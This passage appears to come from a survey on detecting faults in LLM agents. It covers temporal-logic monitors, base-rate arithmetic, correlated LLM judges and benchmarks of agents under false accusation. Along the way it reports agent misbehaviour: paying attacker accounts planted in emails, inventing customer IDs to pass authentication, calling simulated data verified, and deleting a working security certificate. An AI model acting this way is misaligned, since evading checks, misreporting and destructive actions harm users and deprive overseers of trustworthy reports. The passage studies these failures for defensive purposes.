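Better record-keeping alone wouldn't have supplied the missing approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve what the agent proposes. STAC allows more conversation, but the user gave permission before the harmful step in only three of its 483 chains.

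τ-bench, the collection of customer-service tasks, is quite different. Its agents must ask customers to confirm changes, and Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs. They couldn't measure detection there because τ-bench doesn't include labelled attacks. A fair test of approval rules would need conversations like those in τ-bench and attack labels like those in AgentDojo.

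### Rules about payees, recipients and time

Some rules can use information that AgentDojo does record. Consider two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the second, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The last call looks equally ordinary in both runs, but the earlier lookup distinguishes them. A monitor can search for

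transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆ known_payee(p)

which is true when the agent sends money to p and p has not appeared before as a sender or recipient in the account data. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a similar rule for email, which flags a message only if the recipient hasn't appeared in a directory field such as a contact or meeting participant.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
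| Any payment without approval (banking) | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Payment to an unknown payee (banking) | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Any export without approval (workspace) | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Email to an unknown recipient (workspace) | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

These figures are lower than those for the suites because each row covers one rule instead of all five. The payee rule flags successful attacks 2.9 times as often as harmless runs, an improvement on 1.8 times for the general payment rule. It cannot avoid the remaining false alarms, because a legitimate first payment to a new supplier also goes to an unknown payee. It also depends on account data in the trace, which an attacker may be able to influence.

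The exact size of the improvement is uncertain with so few harmless runs, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models. In these runs, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not have added any, because it flags only payments that the general rule already flags. Their reported p-value (5.3 × 10⁻²³) is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the number of alarms removed is more informative.

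The gain shrinks when the refined rules are used alongside the other general ones, because many harmless runs still set off one of those other rules. Across all four suites, replacing both general rules with their refined versions reduced false alarms from 29.0% to 24.2% of harmless runs, while detection fell only from 69.9% to 69.4%.

The three collections record the order of events but not their times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules about elapsed time. One rule allowed an agent to export data only within 24 hours of consent. The monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. Another rule flagged a third operation of the same device within six hours. These tests show that the monitor can apply such rules, but not how often agents break them.

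### Errors in translating tool names

A monitor checks events that a translation program produces from the agent's actions, so a translation mistake can make a correct rule give wrong verdicts. In one such mistake, "ack" matched the names of Slack tools, and 595 calls, such as inviting a user to Slack, counted as approvals. Each one silenced every later alarm in its run. Fixing this raised detection in the Slack suite from 40.3% to 63.9%.

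The program also used the word "transaction" to mark tools as financial, so it treated an agent that only looked up recent transactions as if it were spending money. After both corrections, overall detection had risen from 61.6% to 70.1% and false alarms had fallen from 31.7% to 29.3%.

To check for remaining mistakes, the researchers classified 54 tools by hand without knowing how their choices would affect detection. The program matched their labels exactly on 47. Using the hand-made labels for all 54 raised AgentDojo detection to 79.9%, but it also raised false alarms to 43.9%, because the labels identified more risky actions and these are also common in harmless runs. More accurate labels can't fix this problem, since the rule requires approvals that nobody had a chance to give.

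A stricter version, which ignored any tool that seemed to belong to more than one kind, lowered STAC detection to 61.7%. A formal monitor's results can vary by ten percentage points or more depending on choices about how to interpret tool names, and nobody has formally verified those choices.

### A trace with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields:

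- the time, the actor and the session
- the tool, the kind of action, the object it affects and the recipient
- the source of the information and how far to trust that source
- an identifier for the approval
- the relevant state before and after the event

The three collections record tools and actions, and about a third to a half of the AgentDojo and STAC runs reveal an object or recipient. None of the collections has real timestamps, approval identifiers, session identifiers, states or levels of trust. The software that runs an agent has all this information when the agent calls a tool, so it should be easy to record.

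For the invoice agent, tying each approval identifier to one invoice would keep the monitor from counting the approval of the €1,200 payment as approval of the €850 one. Timestamps would let it measure payment delays. No field would let it detect that the agent's report was misleading.

The proposal is sensible, but no one has yet measured its benefit. Kekatos and colleagues tried to test what each additional field contributes, but they could not test approvals or times because the banking runs contained neither. The fields also can't help if the setting gives no one a chance to approve, or if whoever keeps the log fills them in incorrectly.

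### What complete conformance means

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure. The paper's system, Agent-C, reached 100% conformance with its stated constraints on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks.

Agent-C checks each tool call before it takes effect. Developers write rules such as "before the agent opens an order, it must have identified the customer who owns that order". Whenever the model proposes a call, a solver determines whether the trace could still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. If the model's internal probabilities are available, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the unfinished call and continue differently. Otherwise, it has to prompt the model again.

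The table compares the same models with and without Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model and tasks | Followed policy, without Agent-C | Followed policy, with Agent-C | Completed task, without Agent-C | Completed task, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
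| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Agent-C also improved compliance when users were hostile. In 17 retail tasks where the user wanted something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 23.5% of runs on its own and in 100% with Agent-C.

Agent-C's perfect score follows from its design. Kamath and colleagues prove that it never passes on a call that breaks the rules, so a score below 100% would have meant a bug in the software or a flaw in the proof. The comparison with unrestricted models is more informative because it shows how often capable models break rules stated in their instructions.

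Conformance is the share of runs that break none of the written rules. It doesn't measure coverage, because an agent can conform perfectly while the rules cover few of the faults that matter. With Agent-C, both models followed every rule in the airline tasks but still failed more than half of the tasks. In some failed runs the agent may have made a wrong booking, and in others it may have given up, but the completion rate doesn't separate the two.

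A rule can also be weaker than the policy it represents. The retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" without checking that the card exists, though the refund tool may well make that check.

Monitors can also miss actions that the customer never approved. τ-bench has no tool that records a customer's consent, so the researchers added one called action_confirmed, which the agent itself calls. If the agent misreads a customer's reply as a yes, the trace will contain an approval and the rule will be satisfied.

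With suitable rules, Agent-C would have prevented two of the invoice agent's five faults: the payment without approval and the payment to an account from an email. It wouldn't have caught the wrong total or the misleading report, because its rules apply to tool calls and those two faults are in what the agent tells the clerk.

### Where formal work concentrates

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing requirements for agents. Temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 of them. Fifteen studies check an agent's plan before it acts, and most of those require a finite workflow fixed in advance. Eight check during the run, mostly to block actions. Six evaluate runs afterwards, and none of these uses temporal logic, so the kind of test Kekatos and colleagues performed is unusual.

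A fixed workflow makes proof much easier. If the company requires every invoice to go through lookup, approval and payment, a program can check every route through those steps and prove that none reaches payment without approval. AgentProof, one of the systems in the survey, does this in less than a second for workflows of up to 5,000 steps. Ten of the 18 workflows it checked failed a rule about human approval. But many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete workflow to check beforehand.

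Writing the rules is the main bottleneck, according to Dantas and colleagues. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language on one benchmark, 96.1% of the translations were grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. However, Kamath and colleagues found that a small agent did exactly as well on the retail tasks with Agent-C rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as with the hand-written ones. Retail policies are short and explicit, though, and equal results on one set of tasks don't prove that two sets of rules mean the same thing.

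The survey also describes a study in which a guard on τ-bench agents blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication, and others found different unsafe routes. Agent-C, by contrast, raised completion rates, perhaps because it makes the model find a permitted call. The two systems used different rules and models, so we can't tell from this comparison why their results differed.

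Dantas and colleagues gave the lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims. When they repeated their search to check their methods, all three reviewers accepted ten earlier studies that the original search had missed, so the survey's counts give a rough picture of where researchers have worked.

### Contradictions already in the trace

Traces can also reveal mistakes without a formal monitor. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied (72%), the trace already contained evidence contradicting the mistake, but agents seldom acted on it. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

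A written check could have used some of this evidence. Wang and colleagues found 25 failures that began with a fabrication, including some in which agents passed placeholder text such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool. A program can easily reject known placeholders, and it can require every stored fact to cite a tool result. Loops are also easy to detect. In a run from another benchmark, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A limit on turns without progress would have ended the loop much sooner.

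The largest group of failures, 40 runs, began when an agent with adequate information made a wrong decision. A checker has to detect that a web page or a colleague's message conflicts with the plan to catch one of these. In the gym example, the word "simulated" is an obvious warning, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand, and a rule against it would also flag honest descriptions of simulations.

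Wang and colleagues also judged which kind of control would have addressed each failure most directly.

| Most direct control | Failed runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Requiring a source for stored facts | 20 |
| Fixing the task and its limits at the start | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 17 |
| Limits on loops and stalled runs | 14 |
| An independent judge | 11 |
| Tests of the result | 8 |
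| Other controls | 8 |

Source requirements, loop limits, and tests are the easiest of these controls to write as deterministic checks, and together they account for 42 of the 95 runs (44%). That is a generous estimate of what written checks could do, because a program would first have to identify which facts need a source. Some of the other controls could also be partly deterministic. An independent judge was the most direct control in only 11 runs, but it would have reached 70, more than any other. All these counts include the 27 runs without contradicting evidence.

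These figures also come from the language model that annotated the traces, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Noticing a problem might not have been enough to save a run, since something flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs and no response completely removed the error. In 92 of the runs, the agents touched no shared or third-party system, so there were almost no payments, deletions or other actions with outside effects. The approval rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested would therefore have had little to protect.

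The study analyzed only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain evidence that contradicts something an agent believed along the way, so the study can't show how many false alarms a check for contradictions would raise.

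## How much an alarm proves: error rates and base rates

How strongly an alarm supports a finding of fault depends on the detector's error rates and on how common faults are. Most runs of a working agent should contain no fault, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. The rate can also be high, as with Kekatos and colleagues' temporal rules, which flagged 29% of harmless runs.

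### Checks, a monitor and a judge

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey compares two checks with the monitor trained on healthy runs, using the same episodes and the same failure labels. The total check recalculates the sum that the agent reports, and the coverage check tests whether the agent made every call the task required. The agent ran at temperatures of 0.2, its normal setting, and 0.9.

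| | Failures caught at 0.2 | False alarms at 0.2 | Failures caught at 0.9 | False alarms at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total check | 60% | 0 of 63 | 65% | 0 of 38 |
| Total and coverage checks | 96% | 0 of 63 | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 | 40% | 6 of 38 |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures among the episodes at temperature 0.2, so the checks might fit those episodes better than others. To test this, Dubey froze the checks and collected 120 more episodes with different tasks. The total check caught 54% of the failures, both checks together caught 93%, and neither raised a false alarm on the 64 successful runs. The small drop suggests that the checks generalize beyond the failures they were based on.

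However, the later episodes involved the same kind of task. Of their 56 failures, 36 were arithmetic errors, which a program that redoes the sum should almost always catch. The checks caught all 36, but only four of the eight runs in which the agent hallucinated. The comparison included nothing like the invoice agent's slow drift or the wording of its misleading report, so it can't show how checks and monitors compare on such faults.

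Dubey also measured an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labelled prompts from collected episodes. It detected 54.8% of the faults (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms in 5.2% of the fault-free cases (2% to 13%). The judge caught every abrupt change of goal but only 18% of the cases in which the agent relied on corrupted information. The monitor caught all of those corruption cases on the same set of runs. A stronger model might well be a better judge, but an earlier simulation by Dubey shows the risk of assuming error rates instead of measuring them. In the simulated system, the monitor decides when to call a judge, which was assumed to detect 90% of faults with 2% false alarms. Under that assumption, the system kept 82% of the detections that a judge called at every step would make. With the measured rates, it kept 43%.

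### What a count of zero allows

A check that raised no false alarms on 63 runs may still raise them on others. Suppose its true false-alarm rate is f and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no false alarm in n fault-free runs is then

(1 − f)ⁿ

If the true false-alarm rate is 4.6%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 63 fault-free cases is 5%. At any higher rate the chance is smaller, so seeing none rules out rates above 4.6% with 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a rate of 3%. The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

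| Fault-free runs without a false alarm | Where the figure comes from | Highest false-alarm rate compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dubey's checks on a second language model | 26% |
| 63 | Dubey's checks at temperature 0.2 | 4.6% |
| 64 | The same checks, frozen, on later episodes | 4.6% |
| 1,825 | Dubey's check on the shape of tool results | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | Hypothetical | 0.01% |

The limit for 1,825 runs is probably too optimistic, because many of the runs were similar and so were not independent tests. The 63 runs are enough to show that the total check raises fewer false alarms than the monitor. The monitor's 11 false alarms imply a true rate between about 10% and 29%, well above the highest rate consistent with the check's record.

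### From an alarm to the probability of a fault

The probability that an alarm is right follows from Bayes' rule:

P(fault | alarm) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all runs that are faulty and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all runs that are flagged.

Suppose one in every 1,000 runs of the invoice agent is faulty, and the company uses a monitor with the error rates in Dubey's comparison. Of 100,000 runs, 100 are faulty and the monitor flags 54 of them. It also flags about 17,400 of the 99,900 sound runs, so about 0.3% of its alarms are correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, finding one fault takes 27 hours on average.

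The table gives the same calculation for other detectors. It includes three possible false-alarm rates for the total check because we can't determine the true rate from the 63 runs.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 11 in 63 | 54 | about 17,400 | 0.3% |
| LLM judge | 5.2% | 55 | about 5,200 | 1.0% |
| Total check | 4.6% | 60 | about 4,600 | 1.3% |
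| Total check | 0.01% | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Total check | 0% | 60 | 0 | 100% |

The check's alarms could be almost always right or almost always wrong, and a test on 63 sound runs can't distinguish these possibilities.

The monitor looked much better in the experiment because nearly half of the runs there had failed. If half the runs were faulty, about three-quarters of its alarms would be right. If a company tested it on such a mixture and then installed it where one run in 1,000 is faulty, nearly every alarm would be false, even though neither error rate had changed.

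An alarm from the monitor is still evidence, since it roughly triples the probability of a fault, from 0.1% to 0.3%. Silence is weaker evidence, raising the probability that a run is sound only from 99.9% to 99.94%.

### Axelsson's result for intrusion detection

Computer security researchers have faced this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how few false alarms a system that detects intrusions into computers can raise and still be useful. He imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, where the computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, and assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If we group the records into events of ten, two in every 100,000 events are intrusions.

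With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events, 66% of alarms would be right even if the system detected every intrusion, and 58% would be right if it detected 70% of them. The false-alarm rate makes a far larger difference. At 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and at most two correct ones, so about 2% of alarms would be right.

Axelsson believed that a security officer would start ignoring the alarms well before that point. Studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships supported him, but nobody had tested this in intrusion detection. In the published results he then reviewed, the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for his scenario, while some systems that looked for the signatures of known attacks came close to what it required.

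He described his probabilities as subjective and pointed out that an intruder posing as a legitimate user could affect far more than ten records, which would make detection easier. He also wrote that nobody had proved it impossible for detectors to reach the required standard.

His figures don't transfer to AI agents, whose faults may be much more common than break-ins. But his attention to the unit of measurement is useful, because some monitors test every step of a run. If such a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per step and its errors are independent, it will flag 4.9% of sound 50-step runs.

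### Repeatable verdicts and unknown error rates

A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same trace, and its alarm can prove a narrow claim by logic alone, without statistics. If the program works and the trace is accurate, an alarm from the total check proves that the agent's total differs from the sum of the amounts in the tool results.

A deterministic check can still raise false alarms, so its reliability as evidence of a fault is a statistical question. The clerk might have asked the agent to leave a disputed invoice out of the total, in which case the agent was right and the check was wrong. How often this happens depends on the company's clerks and suppliers. It could be estimated by running the check once on each of a thousand traces without faults, but not by running it a thousand times on one trace, which would give the same verdict every time.

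The 1.3% figure for the total check assumes the highest false-alarm rate that the test couldn't exclude, so the chance that an alarm is right may be higher. Anyone who reads the check can also see that few innocent circumstances would trigger it.

More importantly, Bayes' rule as applied above gives the probability of a fault for someone who knows only that an alarm went off. The total check also shows the evidence behind its alarm. Once the company has seen confirmations for €1,200, €850 and €430 beside a reported total of €2,840, the overall share of false alarms matters much less, and the company can look for a disputed invoice in the clerk's request. The monitor's score comes without such evidence, so two detectors with identical error rates can differ greatly in how easily people can discard their false alarms.

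### Error rates in another setting

All these calculations assume that error rates measured in one setting apply in another, which is often false. Dubey found that a monitor calibrated on one language model flagged 75% of another model's healthy runs.

Detection rates can also change with how long an agent's runs continue after a fault. After recalibration, the same monitor detected 57% of the failures in long research tasks with a Qwen model but only 38% with Gemini on the same tasks. The faulty Gemini runs tended to end sooner, typically four steps after the fault instead of eight, so the monitor had less time to accumulate evidence. Among runs with similar time left after the fault, the detection rates were 56% and 53%.

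The checks transferred better, catching all 110 failures on Llama 3.1 without retuning. They also raised no false alarms, but only ten runs succeeded, so this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. The tasks and tools were the same as before, so the result doesn't show how the checks would handle different ones. For example, if suppliers began to issue credit notes, which reduce what the company owes, the total check might flag correct totals unless it had a new rule.

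A detector should be tested on new kinds of ordinary activity as well as new faults. Axelsson describes an evaluation of intrusion detectors for the US defence research agency DARPA, in which detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were unfamiliar but false-alarm rates didn't rise. He suspected this was because the experimenters had varied the attacks but not the harmless network traffic. For an agent's monitor, new ordinary activity could include a new group of suppliers, a busy month or an updated tool, all without any fault.

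### When several alarms count as one

A second alarm can make up for a low base rate, provided that it adds new information. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this, which uses odds instead of probabilities. Odds of 1 to 999 are the same as a probability of 1 in 1,000. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by d / f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

odds after the alarms = odds before × (d₁ / f₁) × (d₂ / f₂) × …

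For Dubey's judge, d / f is about 10.5. If one run in 1,000 is faulty, an alarm from one such judge raises the probability of a fault to 1%. Alarms from two raise it to 10%, and alarms from three to 54%. These figures multiply the judges' ratios together, which is valid only if their errors are independent, both among faulty runs and among sound ones. If three judges always make the same mistakes, alarms from all three raise the probability only to 1%.

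Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far LLM judges depart from independence. The judges had to choose the better of two responses, and the researchers recorded which items each judge got wrong. They summarised the overlap with an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. n_eff equals n when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated.

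Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompt styles each, had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

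The effective number measures how precisely a panel's average error rate is known. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. On one dataset, a mixed panel of strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. A few accurate judges with similar errors can vote more accurately than many independent but weaker ones.

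Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar result by having nine models from seven families classify the relation between two sentences, for example as a contradiction. The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. Neither study used agent traces, but they still give a good reason not to treat a unanimous panel as near-proof of a fault.

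Detectors with different designs can make the same errors too. In the 1,002 episodes on which Dubey compared the main monitor with the simpler one that has no memory, both detected the fault in 372 and both missed it in 300. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed it in about 204. The two monitors read the same measurements, and some faults leave little trace in them.

With deterministic checks, the shared cause is often the record. If the invoice agent's log loses a page, a check for register lookups and a check for approvals may both raise an alarm about the same invoice, and a judge that reads the same log may raise a third. All three alarms would then come from one missing page. A complaint from the supplier would add much more evidence than another alarm based on the log, because it doesn't depend on the log.

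Combining detectors can also catch more kinds of fault. Dubey's judge and monitor are useful together because one is good at detecting changes of goal and the other corrupted information. To get this benefit, a company has to act when either raises an alarm, so it gets the false alarms of both. If it waits for both to raise an alarm, it gets fewer false alarms but misses most of the faults that only one of them can detect.

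### When a score is a probability

Many detectors produce a score between 0 and 1. We can read this score as the probability of a fault only if we know it is calibrated, which means that about 80% of runs with a score of 0.8 are faulty, and likewise for other values.

Dubey's monitor can convert its score into a confidence level by comparing it with the scores of healthy runs. A level of 0.99 means that about 1% of healthy runs score higher. It doesn't mean that the run has a 99% chance of being faulty. If one run in 1,000 is faulty and half of faulty runs score above that level, only about 5% of the runs above it are faulty.

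Labelled examples of failures make it possible to fit real probabilities. In simulated data, fitting brought Dubey's figures within about 0.03 of the observed frequencies on average. But a fitted probability depends on the base rate in the examples. If half of the examples are faulty and a run has a 90% probability of being faulty, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 0.9% where one run in 1,000 is faulty.

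A detector must also be calibrated for the event of interest. PrefixGuard's classifier estimates the probability that a run will fail, so even a perfect forecast would not give the probability that the run contains a fault.

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, calls this question score identification and distinguishes it from two more familiar problems, sampling error and misspecification. Sampling error comes from having too few observations, so more data reduces it. Misspecification comes from using a wrong model of the world, and more samples from that model can't correct it. A score can fail to identify the quantity people take it to measure, however much data they have.

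Alzahrani's example agent chooses investments in a simulated market and contains no language model. Before each decision, it generates scenarios of future returns, and a gate decides whether they are good enough to use. The gate compares actual losses with the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios. That comparison can't establish whether the estimated average is correct, because no scoring method that uses this average alone reliably favours the true value. A score that also used the point where the worst 5% begins could. Alzahrani therefore classifies the claim that the gate certifies good decisions as "unsupported". Bypassing the gate had no visible effect on the agent's results, so nobody would have discovered the problem from them.

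Retries also matter, because an error rate measured on first attempts doesn't apply to the version that finally passes. The investment agent may regenerate rejected scenarios up to three times, which favours scenarios that satisfy the gate. Suppose the invoice agent may likewise rewrite a report until an LLM judge accepts it, and the judge wrongly accepts a misleading report 20% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, a misleading report has a 59% chance of being accepted within four attempts.

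Alzahrani recommends recording each claim with its evidence, the conditions under which it holds, and one of four verdicts: supported, unsupported, unresolved or not evaluated. For a new detector, the claim "this score is the probability of a fault" should start as not evaluated. A test on labelled runs could support the claim, but only for the agent and tasks tested.

### What injected faults measure

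Most of the error rates in this field come from faults that researchers injected, which may differ from natural faults. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, for example, Sauron did much worse on real errors than on injected ones. An injected fault can also lead to very different behaviour from one run to the next.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,191 runs of five agent configurations on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. In one kind of test, an agent asks a tool to change a flight reservation. The researchers block the change but let the tool report success. The agent can find this out by reopening the reservation. If it tells the customer that the flight has changed, it has adopted the false information.

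It is tempting to count every adoption as a case of ignoring contrary evidence, but the agent may not have seen any such evidence. The researchers therefore recorded when evidence against the false information appeared in each run. Of 141 runs with blocked changes, 101 ended in adoption:

| When the agent saw contrary evidence | Runs with adoption |
|---|---|
| Before it first used the false information | 17 |
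| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

False information spread into the agent's work in all 101 runs, but only 17 of them can support the claim that an agent relied on it despite having seen the truth. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adopted the false report in all 30 of its runs without ever seeing the contrary evidence, so its 100% adoption rate doesn't measure how it treats such evidence.

A small change to the tools could greatly alter the result. In a paired test of 115 cases, the researchers injected the same fault in both versions but removed from one a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again. Without the cue, the number of agents that saw the truth in time fell from 54 to 0, and adoptions rose from 76 to 115.

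These results also matter for measuring detectors. When the researchers altered the type of a stored payment method, the tool's answer was wrong in all 150 runs, but agents relied on it in only 89. Counting all 150 runs as faulty would score a detector's alarms on the other 61 as correct, even though the agents in those runs had done nothing wrong.

The automated methods that He and colleagues tested often made this mistake. An LLM judge given a description of the injected error flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on that error, compared with 5 of 32 runs without an injected error. The judge detected a problem but attributed it to the agent. A test that uses only clean runs as controls would miss most of these false alarms, so it should also include runs in which a tool malfunctions and the agent handles the problem.

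SSCBench covers only four kinds of error in two settings, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Human reviewers agreed with its automatic labels for adoption in 111 of 120 cases. The comparisons by timing don't establish that timing caused the differences, because agents that look for evidence early may be more careful in other ways.

Injecting faults at random can bias a comparison between runs with and without faults, even when every tool call has the same chance of a fault. Adeniji and colleagues, whose calculator gave a wrong result 15% of the time, point out that runs with more calls are more likely to receive a fault. The chance of at least one is 39% in a run with three calls and 91% in a run with 15. Runs that struggle or loop make more calls, so runs with faults would look worse even if the faults did no harm. The researchers therefore compared runs by whether the first call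 was faulty, which was determined at random before the agent could get into trouble. By this measure, a fault reduced accuracy by 5 to 54 percentage points, depending on the model.

### What a false accusation can cost

A false alarm sent to a reviewer wastes only the reviewer's time, but if the alarm goes back to the agent as an instruction to fix its work, the agent may damage something that was correct.

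In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to false accusations. Their benchmark has 365 tasks in six domains. In every scored run, the work is verifiably correct before anyone complains. In some tasks the agent has just done the work, and in others it inherits the work along with saved evidence for it. A message or file then falsely blames the work for a later problem without proposing a remedy. The files available to the agent contain reasons to think the work is right, but the facts that would settle the matter are in a system it can't reach. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

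In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. No replacement certificate exists, and removing the current one would cut off secure access to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged these constraints but removed the certificate anyway. The researchers measure harm by replaying 60 secure connections to the site after the agent finishes. All 60 succeed if the certificate is still in place and all fail if the agent has removed it.

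The researchers ran 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. The table gives six of them.

| Model | Accepted the accusation at least partly | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

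Agents sometimes did damage without accepting blame. Claude Opus 5 cited evidence that supported the work and then made a harmful change to it in 11.5% of its runs, more than half of the runs in which it did harm. Weaker models more often accepted the accusation and then acted on it. Accusations were especially effective in the project's own instruction files, where the agent accepted the blame and made a destructive change in 39.7% of runs.

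An LLM classified whether agents had accepted the blame, and its classifications matched those of experts in 85% of the runs the experts audited. The damage figures don't depend on these classifications, because they come from replaying fixed events. The accusations in this study came from people and project files, not automated detectors, and agents might respond differently to an alarm.

Still, frequent false alarms are worrying when agents are compliant. If one run in 1,000 has a fault, the monitor in the earlier example raises about 17,400 false alarms for every 54 correct ones. If every alarm led to an instruction to the agent, and the agent damaged correct work in 12.5% of the false cases, it would harm nearly 2,200 sound runs and repair at most 54 faulty ones.

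Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards with two models in four kinds of agent software. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed them again reduced it to 11.9%, and applying this block only when the agent seemed to be giving in reduced it to 10.8%. But every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have scored perfectly. The study doesn't show how often these safeguards would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

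Dubey's repair experiment provides some evidence about the effect of correct alarms. When the checks flagged a run, Dubey returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and let it continue. Retrying alone rescued 16% of the failed runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the correct figure, rescued 45% and raised the share of successful runs from 52% to 73%. No correct run was made worse, because the checks had not flagged any.
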